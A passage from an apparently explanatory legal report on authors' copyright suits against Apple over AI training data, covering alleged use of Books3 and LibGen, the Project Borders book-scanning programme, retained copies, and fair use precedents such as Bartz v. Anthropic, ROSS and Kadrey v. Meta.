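This objection is weaker for the second generation. By 2025 Apple had improved the way it extracted text from documents, and its crawler, Applebot, could simulate a visitor's clicks on complicated sites. Apple also gathered PDFs from the web to train its models to read text in images. Pirated books also turn up on ordinary websites, so Applebot could have copied some without visiting a shadow library.

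Apple filtered the data it collected. The steps it listed in 2024 remove profanity, some personal information, duplicates, low-quality text and pages that overlap with common AI tests. None of them checks whether a page is an unauthorised copy, and an unauthorised copy of a well-edited novel might score well on a quality filter. The authors allege that Apple also trained the classifiers behind these filters on unlicensed works, but Apple admits only that it trained them on text.

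In its answer, Apple said it lacked knowledge about "shadow libraries" and "a web scraper like Applebot", and it denied the rest of the allegation. If Apple still has its crawl records, they should show which sites Applebot visited and which files it copied. The authors can ask for those records in discovery.

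## Shadow libraries, scanned print books and the copies Apple kept

In 2025 the authors had good documentary evidence that Apple obtained books through Books3, but little more than inference for other routes. In November 2026 they went much further, alleging that Apple obtained books through Library Genesis (LibGen) and similar sites, bought and scanned print books, and kept the copies permanently.

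### What the November complaint adds

| Accusation | 2025 complaints | November 2026 complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Apple took books from LibGen and similar sites | Applebot probably reached such sites | Apple obtained books through them |
| Apple bought and scanned print books | Absent | Project Borders, begun in 2025 |
| Apple kept copies for future models | Datasets and crawled web pages | These and the scanned books |
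| Apple used e-book files from its own Apple Books store | In Martinez-Conde and Macknik's suit only | Absent from the lawyers' outline |

The public accounts of the new complaint are short. Keller Rohrback outlines it in two paragraphs. The Publisher covers Project Borders in one, which it credits to a 2 December post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Both accounts describe the authors' allegations but not the evidence for them.

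A third account, Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026), is more detailed but less trustworthy. It is a news item from a company that sells AI writing software. It says the complaint includes a cost comparison, a remark by an Apple engineer and a description of where the scans went. These details are less certain than the programme's name and starting year, because neither of the other accounts mentions them.

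### The LibGen accusation

LibGen offers free downloads of a huge collection of books and articles. Hendrix and Roberson's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) listed it with Bibliotik, Sci-Hub and Anna's Archive as "notorious" shadow libraries. Z-Library is a separate site that began as a LibGen offshoot, though the complaint gave it as another name for LibGen. Apart from Books3, Hendrix and Roberson had no direct evidence that Apple had used any of these collections, only the argument that Applebot could reach them.

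By February 2026 the authors had broadened their argument. A heading in their consolidated complaint, reproduced in Apple's answer, stated that all of Apple's language models and classifiers "likely used multiple shadow libraries." Judging by Apple's replies, the authors supported this with a blog post from Anna's Archive, filings from other lawsuits and the conduct of other AI companies. This is mostly evidence about the industry. If several of Apple's rivals took books from pirate sites, it is more plausible that Apple did too, but a court would want evidence tying Apple to a particular site.

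In their outline of the November complaint, the lawyers list shadow libraries, Applebot and scanning as three ways in which Apple obtained books, and they no longer write "likely". If the complaint separates them in the same way, the authors are now accusing Apple of deliberately getting books from LibGen, as well as collecting some with a crawler. That would matter a good deal for wilfulness, because an engineer who downloads books from LibGen would almost certainly know it is a pirate site, while one who loads a ready-made dataset may not know what is in it.

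Public accounts of the November complaint name only one site, LibGen. They don't say when Apple allegedly used it, which employees did so, or which models were trained on the books. The February heading covered every model, but only as likely to have been trained on them.

According to The Publisher, the authors allege that Apple used copies of their books from shadow libraries. This could refer specifically to LibGen, or it could repeat the accusation they have made since 2025 about Books3, which also came from a shadow library.

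The plaintiffs' lawyers may have found their clients' titles in a list of files that Apple downloaded, which would make this accusation about as strong as the one over OpenELM. Or they may have found the titles on LibGen and inferred that Apple downloaded them, which would make it weaker. The *Class Action Complaint* filed by two professors, Martinez-Conde and Macknik, includes an example of the weaker kind. It says that *Champions of Illusion* can be found in LibGen, which shows only that Apple could have copied the book from there.

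Their example shows why the authors want a second pirate source. Martinez-Conde and Macknik said *Sleights of Mind* was in Books3, but for *Champions of Illusion* they pointed to LibGen. Books3 also can't include a novel published in 2022, because the Pile already contained all of Books3 in December 2020. LibGen kept growing and has millions of books, while Books3 has fewer than 200,000. If the authors can prove that Apple downloaded a large part of LibGen, many more copyright owners would have a claim.

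Apple's only public response dates from March, before the authors revised the accusation. Apple said it lacked knowledge about shadow libraries, agreed that the authors appeared to be quoting the Anna's Archive post, and denied the rest of that paragraph. It has therefore formally denied the February version, but it did not explicitly say that it never downloaded books from LibGen. That omission reveals little, because lawyers seldom volunteer such statements early in a case. No answer to the November version is public.

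### Project Borders

The authors allege that in 2025 Apple began a programme called Project Borders, in which it bought print books and scanned them to train its AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta also had scanning programmes, called Project Panama and Project Vellum respectively, according to Tech Brew (2026) and The Publisher.

Apple paid for the print books it scanned, but a buyer's right to lend, resell or throw away a book doesn't include a right to reproduce the text. Scanning produces an image of every page, and software then turns the images into a text file, so both the images and the file are new copies. The authors can therefore plead the scans as infringement under the same section of the Copyright Act as the pirated files, and Apple would need a defence such as fair use. That defence is stronger for the scans than for Books3, because in June 2025 Judge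 William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that scanning lawfully purchased books was fair use.

The Publisher notes that Project Borders began in the same year as that ruling but doesn't give the month. The order of events could affect whether any infringement was wilful. If Apple started scanning after the ruling, it could argue it was following what a federal judge had just allowed. If it started earlier, it would have to show another reason to believe the scanning was lawful.

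The starting date also limits which models could have been trained on the scans. OpenELM and the first Apple Intelligence models date from 2024, so they can't have been trained on books scanned in 2025. For the second generation, which Apple described in 2025, the scans would have had to be ready early that year. The five models Apple announced in June 2026, and those it has yet to release, are more likely to have used them. The new accusation therefore adds little to the dispute over what trained the first Apple Intelligence models. It concerns a later period, when Apple may have obtained its books quite differently.

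There is also no public sign that Apple scanned a book by Hendrix, Roberson, Jacobs or McKinnon. As with Books3, the authors need proof about particular titles. Purchase orders and scanning logs should make that proof fairly easy to find, because a company that buys thousands of books has to keep track of them.

### Cheaper than a licence

The authors allege that Apple found it cheaper to buy and scan books than to license e-books, according to Entangled Text. This is easy to believe, because a print book costs the same whatever the buyer plans to do with it, while a publisher negotiating an AI licence can ask for a price based on the text's value to the developer. However, the buyer of a print book doesn't get the permission to make copies that comes with a licence.

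If Apple's records contain such a comparison, it would show that Apple had looked into licences and knew there was a price for what it wanted. The authors could then argue that Apple's scanning replaced a sale they might have made, and perhaps that Apple knew it needed permission. Apple could reply that choosing the cheaper of two lawful options is ordinary business, but that reply is good only if the scanning was lawful.

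A novel's author normally earns a royalty on a new copy but nothing on a second-hand one, so the authors' income from the programme would depend on which kind Apple bought. The public accounts don't show whether the copies were new or second-hand, or whether Apple destroyed them after scanning.

Project Borders also makes an older accusation harder to believe. Martinez-Conde and Macknik alleged, "on information and belief", that Apple had trained its models on the e-book files it sells through Apple Books. They argued that Apple's agreements with publishers allow it only to sell those files. If Apple had been willing to train on its store's very large stock of clean digital text, it would have had much less reason to pay for print copies and scan them page by page. The scanning suggests that by 2025 Apple was treating the store's files as off limits, at least for many titles. Consistent with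 this, the lawyers' outline omits the Apple Books accusation.

The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to LibGen. If Apple had a large pirated collection and was willing to use it, it could have avoided much of the cost of scanning. But Apple may have changed its practice after Hugging Face withdrew Books3 or after other developers were sued. The authors can argue that Apple's decision to start paying for books in 2025 shows it knew what was wrong with how it had obtained them before.

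### What the court kept sealed

Apple asked the court to seal the number of books it had scanned, according to Entangled Text. The Publisher reports that the court granted a request to keep some details of the programme sealed. These are probably the same request, which would mean the count is sealed, but neither account establishes that.

Courts in this district need more than a company's preference for privacy to seal such material. The usual standard appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from the *Bartz* case. Because the public has a right to know whom the courts help and why, a filing that is "more than tangentially related to the merits" may be sealed only for compelling reasons. A complaint is about as close to the merits as a filing can be. Compelling reasons typically include protecting trade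 secrets and business figures that competitors could exploit. The size and cost of a scanning programme could qualify, because a rival could use them to estimate how much book text Apple has and what it paid.

Apple has not publicly responded to the accusation about Project Borders. The closest thing to a response is the sealing, which makes it very likely that Apple did scan books. A company doesn't normally ask a judge to hide how many books it scanned if it scanned none, and a judge would have little reason to protect the details of a programme that didn't exist. However, the sealing isn't an admission, and it doesn't confirm the authors' account of the programme's purpose or scale.

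Without the number of scans, it is unclear what sort of programme this was. A few thousand could have been an experiment or a way to fill gaps in licensed collections, but millions would mean that Apple had set out to build a general library.

### The permanent library

From the start, the authors have accused Apple of keeping its training data. In September 2025, Hendrix and Roberson alleged on information and belief that it had kept thousands of pirated books. A month later, Martinez-Conde and Macknik stated outright that Apple had created a permanent library of its public datasets, though they cited no new evidence. In the November complaint, the authors allege that Apple also kept the scanned books in a permanent library. They also ask the court to order the copies in these libraries destroyed, whereas in 2025 they had asked for the destruction of models and training sets.

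Hendrix and Roberson pleaded Apple's "unauthorized retention" as an infringing use, but it isn't obvious why keeping a copy should be a separate wrong. The Copyright Act gives copyright owners control over acts such as reproducing, adapting and distributing a work, and possession isn't on the list. Someone who owns a pirated DVD, for example, doesn't infringe copyright again by keeping it.

The claim makes more sense as an argument about why Apple made its copies. If Apple downloaded a novel, trained one model on it and deleted the file a month later, it could fairly say that the copy existed only for training. If Apple instead stored the novel where any of its teams could use it for years, the copy would also serve as a library book, which people ordinarily buy. A court that accepts training as fair use might reject this second purpose. Moving files into a central store also usually means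 copying them again, which the authors could cite as another act of reproduction.

Pleading retention separately also targets the defence Apple relies on most. In its answer, Apple describes any copies as "intermediate copies in a technological process" that leads to a transformative product. "Intermediate" poorly describes a permanent archive, though it would suit a file that is deleted once the model is finished. Apple could respond that it builds new models all the time and that the same copy is an intermediate step towards each of them, but that argument would allow almost any archive to count as intermediate forever.

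The limited public evidence comes mainly from Entangled Text. It reports that Apple stored the scans in central repositories, and the authors quote an Apple engineer as saying that the company was building a repository of all the printed information in the world. If the quotation is accurate, it helps the authors, because it describes a collection not tied to any particular model. But it is one engineer's phrase without its context, and people exaggerate about their own projects, so it is not a measure of how many books Apple had.

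The accusation is plausible even without the engineer. Preparing trillions of words of text is expensive, and Apple has built three generations of models in about two years from broadly the same kinds of sources. It would make little sense to delete the data after each one and collect it again. Developers also need old training data to find out why a model behaves as it does.

Martinez-Conde and Macknik alleged that Apple also uses books to test its models and to build filters that stop them from reciting copyrighted text. Such a filter has to compare the model's output with something, so Apple may have to keep some record of a book to protect its author. That would be a relatively sympathetic reason for keeping a copy, but the two professors pleaded that this copy infringes too. Since the first suit in September 2025, Apple has also had a legal duty to preserve evidence, including the datasets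 in dispute, so the fact that it still holds them wouldn't prove much. The authors need records from before the suit, such as retention policies or messages about plans for the data.

Apple admitted in March that it had obtained data to train the models in Apple Intelligence. It didn't admit to keeping a permanent library, and in its answer it denied every allegation it didn't expressly admit. It also didn't say how long it keeps training data or whether it has ever deleted any.

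## Why Apple says the copying was fair use

Apple's main defence is that training a language model uses books for a purpose so different from their original one that the law permits the copying. This defence doesn't depend on where the books came from. Apple also argues that courts have long protected copies that a company makes inside a technical process and never shows to customers. It warns that liability would punish the use of copyrighted works "to advance research and technological innovation".

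To defend its training, Apple quotes two judges in the same federal district who ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books is highly transformative. Apple doesn't mention that one of them, Judge William Alsup, also held that fair use did not excuse the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and kept. That holding is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Apple is right to ask the court to judge each use of a work separately, but Alsup used the same test to reach his holding on the pirated books.

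### The cases on "back-end" copying

Apple cites six older decisions to show that courts accept copying inside a "back-end" process that produces something new. Four of them bind the judge in Apple's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, because they come from the Supreme Court or the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The other two, *Authors Guild v. Google* and *A.V. v. iParadigms*, come from other appeals courts, so she is free to disagree with them.

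*Sega v. Accolade* (1992) fits Apple's theory best. Accolade wanted to sell its own games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. It bought Sega cartridges, copied the code and studied it to learn what a game needed to run on the console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because copyright doesn't cover a console's technical requirements, and Accolade couldn't discover them without copying the code around them. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court ruled for a company that copied the PlayStation's operating system to build software that ran PlayStation games on an ordinary computer.

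Apple can argue that training does something similar. The software copies a novel to extract grammar, facts and patterns of word use, which nobody owns, and customers never see the novel. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, calls this "non-expressive use". Sag is a law professor who has written about such cases since 2009 and sides with the AI companies on this question.

The authors have two good replies. The first is that Accolade had no use for the artistic side of Sega's games, while AI developers want books largely because they are well written. Alsup accepted evidence that Anthropic valued books for that reason. The second is that Accolade worked from cartridges it had bought. When Anthropic relied on *Sega*, Alsup pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had examined the copies at every stage and confirmed that an intermediate copy can infringe even if the finished product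 doesn't.

Apple's best precedent on piracy is *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007). Google's image search had made thumbnails of photographs on other people's websites, some of which had posted the photographs without permission. The Ninth Circuit still found fair use, because the thumbnails directed users to the pages where the images appeared. So a pirated source doesn't automatically defeat the defence. But Google copied whatever images it found while indexing the whole web, and it kept only small versions. Downloading a collection of complete books differs from that much more than Apple's one-line summary of the case suggests.

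*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is the closest case in subject matter. Google scanned millions of entire books for commercial purposes without asking the authors, and won. But it borrowed the books from libraries that had authorised copies, and it used the scans for a search tool that showed short snippets and limited how much of any one book a person could see. A reader who finds a novel through that tool still has to get a copy to read it, while a language model can write the reader something else to read instead.

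Apple cites *Google v. Oracle* (2021) most prominently, although it is a weaker match. Google copied parts of the Java programming platform into Android, its phone software, so that programmers could use commands they already knew. The Supreme Court ruled for Google, partly because that code was closely tied to its function. Novels have no comparable function. The copied code also stayed in Google's finished product, so the case hardly involved back-end copying.

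### What Judge Alsup decided about Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It put all the copies into a central library that it planned to keep forever, and its engineers picked sets of books from there to train particular models.

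Anthropic argued that all this copying had a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed and applied the four factors separately to the copies used for training, the scans and the pirated library:

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
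| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup compared training to the way people learn to write by reading. Readers may have to pay for a book, he wrote, but it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they remembered or drew on it. The authors argued that Anthropic's models had memorised their books. Alsup assumed they were right but still ruled against them, because they did not allege that any infringing text had reached users of Claude, which used software to filter the model's output.

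Alsup approved the scanning on narrower grounds than Anthropic wanted. He said the scans were fair because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, not because they led to training, as Anthropic had argued. The digital files saved space and made the text searchable. The number of copies didn't go up, and nobody outside the company received one.

Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library. Ordinary libraries also collect books in case they prove useful, but they pay for them. Anthropic had argued that an impressive product excuses every "back-end step, invisible to the public". Alsup rejected that argument outright, which weakens Apple's defense because Apple makes nearly the same argument.

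Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that he did not decide whether a company may pirate books purely for training, a question that matters a great deal here. He didn't need to, because Anthropic had kept its copies for other purposes too. But he made his opinion plain, calling the piracy of books that a company could have bought "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company uses them for training at once and then deletes them. Another judge can disagree with that passage and still follow the rest of the ruling.

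Alsup held that Anthropic's training copies were fair use without distinguishing them by source, although Anthropic had trained on parts of Books3 and LibGen as well as on its scans. On his reasoning, training on a pirated novel could be fair use even if Apple were liable for downloading it. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) and several other law-firm summaries describe his ruling on training too narrowly, as covering "lawfully acquired books".

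The fair use ruling in *Bartz* doesn't bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. One district judge doesn't have to follow another, even in the same district, and the case settled before any appeals court reviewed the ruling. She may well still give it serious weight, because it is one of very few decisions on the question and its facts overlap heavily with the accusations against Apple.

### How the same division would apply to Apple

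If she follows Alsup, the authors' claims over training itself would probably fail for both OpenELM and the Foundation Models. It would matter little to those claims whether the text came from Books3, LibGen, Applebot or a scanner.

The authors could try to distinguish OpenELM from Claude. Alsup stressed that Claude's users never had direct access to the underlying model, whereas Apple published OpenELM's weights for anyone to download, with no filter that Apple controls. If the weights contain compressed copies of books, as Alsup assumed Anthropic's did, then Apple distributed those copies to the public. But the authors would need to prove the memorisation, and models that small, trained for less than one full pass through their data, probably retained very little of most novels. The claim the authors have pleaded since 2025 is also about what went into the models.

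The authors have a much better claim over the downloading of *Books3*. Apple's best answer is that it copied RedPajama only to train a research model, a situation Alsup's ruling left open. For that to work, Apple would have to show what happened to the file afterwards. If the file stayed on a shared server for other teams, Apple's position would resemble Anthropic's. The authors would add that *My Best Friend's Exorcism* was on sale in bookshops, because Alsup distinguished older cases in which the copier had no ordinary way to buy or borrow the material.

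Apple may also say that its researchers took a ready-made dataset in good faith. Under Alsup's approach, this wouldn't make the download fair use. He looked at what a company did with a copy, and thought its state of mind was relevant only to whether the infringement was wilful. Good faith could still greatly reduce any damages Apple owed.

*Bartz* would help Apple least with books from *LibGen*. Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from LibGen, and Alsup refused to excuse it. If the authors can prove that Apple did the same and kept the files, Apple would have to persuade the judge that Alsup was wrong. Apple could also face a claim over uploading if it used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally upload parts of a file while they download it. In the authors' case against Meta, the court has allowed a claim that Meta uploaded books to other people through BitTorrent,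 according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Nothing public shows that Apple used BitTorrent, but the authors' lawyers will certainly have asked.

Apple can cite *Perfect 10* to defend copying by its crawler, Applebot. If Applebot picked up a pirated novel while indexing the web for Siri and Spotlight, the copying was incidental to a search tool, and Alsup accepted that such cases are different. But *Perfect 10* covers only the search index. Feeding the full text to a language model is a separate use, which Apple would defend as training, and storing it for years is a third. The owners of 274 Elvis Presley compositions are already challenging such storage in a suit against Anthropic, filed in the same district on 23 October 2026. They allege that Anthropic put lyrics from web crawls and The Pile into a permanent library. According to Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up*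 (2026), they say this storage infringes regardless of any training. No court has yet accepted that theory for material gathered by a crawler.

The accusation about scanned books would lose the most force. Alsup rejected the complaint that a developer scans books to avoid paying for licences. He assumed that authors could have charged more for digital copies, but held that copyright gives them no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The authors' best reply is that Apple may have handled its books differently. Alsup's reasoning covers a paper book that a company bought, destroyed and replaced with one digital file. If Apple kept the paper copies, or made several master files from each book, it increased the number of copies, which weakens the comparison. The public accounts of Project Borders don't include these details.

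The outcome of the claim about a permanent library would therefore depend on how Apple got each book. Alsup let Anthropic keep its scans indefinitely because it could have kept the paper books that long, but he would not let it keep the pirated files. An Apple engineer's alleged remark about collecting all the world's printed information would do Apple little harm if it had bought every book in the collection.

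It is unclear how *Bartz* applies to the classifiers that Apple uses to filter web pages. Alsup called training transformative because the resulting model writes new text, and a classifier doesn't write anything. *iParadigms* would help Apple more, because the Fourth Circuit approved a plagiarism detector that copied thousands of student papers to check others against them. Both tools use text to assess other text, a purpose very different from that of a novel or an essay. The authors can reply that the students had submitted their papers to the service under an agreement, while no novelist submitted anything to Apple. Alsup also declined to rule on books used for filtering software, so the accusation that Apple copied books to build filters remains open.

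Apple will need to be more forthcoming than Anthropic, which wouldn't say exactly which copies it had used for training and took back a spreadsheet it had handed over. Alsup held these gaps against Anthropic because the party asking for a ruling on fair use has to supply the facts. Apple runs the same risk if it asks for an early ruling while claiming not to know what was in its datasets.

### OpenELM as non-commercial research

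In its answer, Apple repeatedly calls OpenELM a non-commercial research model, an argument Anthropic didn't have. Apple doesn't list research among its eleven defences, so the argument can only help it as part of its fair use defence.

The research argument has some force. Section 107 lists research among the purposes that can be fair, and under the first factor courts consider whether a use is commercial. Apple gave OpenELM away, published its methods, and says it released the code to strengthen the open research community.

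The views of the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, partly support Apple's argument. In a report of 9 May 2025, the Office concluded that non-commercial research is likely to be fair if the resulting model doesn't reproduce the works in its output, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It also concluded that copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be fair. Neither conclusion fully fits OpenELM, which was a research model trained on pirated books, because hardly anyone reads fiction from a three-billion-weight model instead of a novel. The Office treated fair use as a question of fact that depends on the works, their source, the model's purpose, its output and the market for licences, as Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) explains. The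 report is still a pre-publication version, and courts don't have to follow it.

The authors can answer that Apple does research for profit. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, federal courts in New York held in the 1990s that the oil company's scientists had infringed by copying journal articles for their own files. The trial judge thought that copies used directly in the laboratory might have been fair, but there were few of those. So corporate research gets no general exemption, and it matters what the researchers did with each copy. Apple's researchers seem to have used their copies in an experiment, which helps Apple. The authors can ask in discovery whether the researchers also kept the copies on file.

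The authors can quote Anthropic's own lawyer, who told Alsup that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. Alsup quoted this in the *Order on Fair Use* as a fair statement of the problem. The authors will also look for signs that OpenELM was less separate from Apple's business than Apple says. If engineers used its code, data or results to build the Foundation Models, Apple's description of it as "non-commercial" would be much less persuasive. No public evidence shows that they did, apart from the inference that Apple reused its data.

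The outcome could matter to people outside Apple, including academic researchers, who also commonly used RedPajama. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Apple says it used subset of RedPajama dataset containing books for research* argues that anyone who condemns Apple's researchers for using the dataset should probably condemn the academics too. The blog adds that training AI on copyrighted works began in universities, and that lawsuits have now started to reach academic practice.

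If the judge rules against Apple because of its commercial interests, universities could still have a fair use defence, because they are non-profit and educational, which the first factor expressly favours. A ruling that the download itself was unlawful, whatever its purpose, would worry them more, since they downloaded the same file. Even then, the court would have to waive statutory damages if their employees reasonably believed that the copying was fair use. Apple's researchers don't have that protection. A win for Apple on the research point, on the other hand, would protect academics almost automatically.

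### The ROSS ruling and whether Apple needed the books

On 29 September 2026, six months after Apple filed its answer, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on fair use in AI training. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against the AI company in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS wanted to build a competing search tool, and Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. ROSS then paid a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, with questions based on Westlaw's headnotes. The tool answered users' questions with passages from court opinions and never displayed a headnote.

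ROSS argued, as Apple does, that its copying was only intermediate. The court held that such copying is justified only when a company has to do it to reach something copyright doesn't protect, such as the functional code in *Sega*. ROSS could have trained on the opinions themselves, which are free to use. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The court also called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS's tool did the same job as Westlaw.

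The authors' most useful argument is that Apple didn't need Books3. It was probably at most about 3% of OpenELM's training data. Apple could have trained on the rest, and on books whose copyright has expired. For later models it licensed some books and, the authors say, bought others. This suggests that Apple used Books3 because it was free and convenient.

Alsup had already rejected a version of this argument. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, but he required only that the copying be reasonably necessary. A language model needs billions of words, so he thought using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Third Circuit's stricter view of need. Apple can say that the Third Circuit applied that view to a use that was barely transformative, and that courts allow more copying when the purpose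 is very different from the original's.

The Third Circuit avoided deciding cases like Apple's. In a footnote it said that ROSS's tool couldn't generate original expression, unlike the models in *Bartz* and in the litigation against OpenAI. Alsup had distinguished the trial court's ruling against ROSS for the same reason a year earlier. The Third Circuit described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* (2026). So *ROSS* neither binds Judge Gonzalez Rogers nor directly covers the Foundation Models. But its reading of *Sega* doesn't depend on whether the product writes text, so the authors can use it against the intermediate-copying defence that Apple puts first.

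The ruling is also more relevant to Apple's classifiers, which don't generate text either. But the comparison is still poor, because ROSS built a rival to the product it copied from, and a web-page filter is not a substitute for a novel.

### Rulings still to come on generative AI

The US Justice Department sided with AI companies in a brief filed on 1 September 2026 in the OpenAI litigation in New York. It argued that training on copyrighted text is "extraordinarily" transformative, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. The department wants courts to judge training separately from anything a model later writes. It warned that requiring licences could slow American AI development and leave the field to companies rich enough to pay for them. Apple would have difficulty using that last argument, since few companies could pay for licences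 more easily.

The brief has no legal force, and the Justice Department didn't file it in Apple's case. The New York Times replied that copyright law requires AI companies to pay a fair price for the work they build on, as Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* reported. The authors suing Apple have a narrower legal answer, which is that if the court must separate training from output, it should also separate downloading from training.

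OpenAI asked the New York court on 4 September to rule that training on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times had found no decision by 5 November. Even a clear win for OpenAI might offer little guidance on pirated books, because the motion is about journalism.

A decision from Apple's own district could come in the music publishers' case against Anthropic, which is before Judge Eumi Lee. The publishers object to Anthropic's use of song lyrics to train Claude. Lee heard argument on fair use on 21 October but did not rule that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. At another hearing on 30 October, the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of AI output at issue, according to Atkins (2026), in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Apple may have an easier time with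 questions about output, since the authors' case against it is mostly about what went into the models.

In a second suit, the publishers accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics from shadow libraries, so this suit is more relevant to the LibGen accusation. Atkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* that a California federal judge dismissed the claims on 4 November but allowed the publishers to amend them.

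No federal appeals court has ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use, and National Law Review found no pending appeal that would decide it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers may therefore have to rule without Ninth Circuit guidance on the two questions that matter most to Apple, which are whether training on books is fair use and whether it is still fair use when the books are pirated.

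## Whether the copying harms the market for books

The fourth fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the original, could decide whether Apple may train on books without paying. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries and training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria, whose ruling Apple quotes alongside Alsup's, thought training so transformative that authors generally have to win decisively on market harm to win their case. The thirteen authors lost, but Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains at length how other authors might win.

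He described three kinds of harm, and each needs different evidence:

| Harm | How authors lose money | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | People read a book's text in the model's output and don't buy the book | Tests that get long passages out of the model |
| Lost licence fees | The developer trains on a book without paying for permission | Evidence that developers pay for such licences, and a legal rule that counts the missing fee |
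| Market dilution | AI-written books take sales from human-written ones without copying their text | Sales data, and evidence that training on the authors' books made the model a stronger competitor |

The authors' lawyers at Keller Rohrback mention lost licence fees and market dilution, but not reproduction, in their outline of the November 2026 complaint. Apple denied in March that its conduct had harmed the market for the authors' books.

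### How much of a book a model can reproduce

A model that could recite *My Best Friend's Exorcism* would give readers a free substitute for it. To find out how close models come to this, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3 (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

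That probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each of the 50 tokens, so it shrinks quickly. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model would reproduce it at least once in 1,000 attempts. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%, which almost never happens with text it hasn't memorised.

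Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. When the researchers gave it just the opening words of the Harry Potter novel's first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

The evidence in *Kadrey* was very different. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training data and never got more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests with the model most prone to reproducing text, and agreed that Llama couldn't reproduce any significant percentage of a book. Chhabria compared this with *Authors Guild v. Google*, where the court found no significant harm even though users could see scattered snippets adding up to as much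 as 16% of a book.

Both sets of results can be right. The books were mostly different, and very famous novels are quoted all over the web, which probably helps a model memorise them. Meta had also trained its models not to recite, while Cooper and colleagues tested models that only continue a text, not chatbots.

Apple's small models are much less likely than Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised a whole novel. The largest OpenELM model has less than a twentieth as many weights and trained on about 500 tokens per weight, so it could have kept the exact wording of only a small part of its data. The first AFM-on-device model trained on even more data per weight, over 2,300 tokens. These models could still have memorised some passages, particularly OpenELM if its training data included Books3 twice. AFM-server is larger and would need its own test.

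Cooper and colleagues emphasise findings about Meta's models, which can't settle the question for Apple's because memorisation varied so much between models and books. Anyone can run the same test on OpenELM, since Apple published the weights. AFM is probably harder for outsiders to test, but the plaintiffs' experts can ask for access in discovery. The test could matter even if Apple's models have never produced a page of a novel for a user, because Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a book may itself be an infringing copy.

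### Lost licence fees

The authors say that Apple should have paid them for permission to train on their books, and that a market for such permissions already exists. In their *Class Action Complaint*, Hendrix and Roberson pointed to a collective AI licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells permissions to copy published works, and to a licensing platform called Created by Humans. They cited estimates that the market for AI training licences is worth about $2.5 billion a year and could approach $30 billion within a decade. Those figures aren't limited to books, so they are of little help in estimating what a novel would earn.

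Apple's own deals are better evidence, and they make it hard for Apple to argue that nobody pays for training data. The authors allege that Apple agreed to pay Shutterstock, a stock-image company, an estimated $25 million to $50 million to use "hundreds of millions" of images, videos and music files. That would be at most about 25 cents a file. In its answer, Apple admits that it made the agreement, which covers machine-learning models, but doesn't confirm the price. It also admits that it contacted Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC about their archives of news articles. Prices for images and news are a poor guide to the price of a novel, but Apple also licensed books for its second-generation models.

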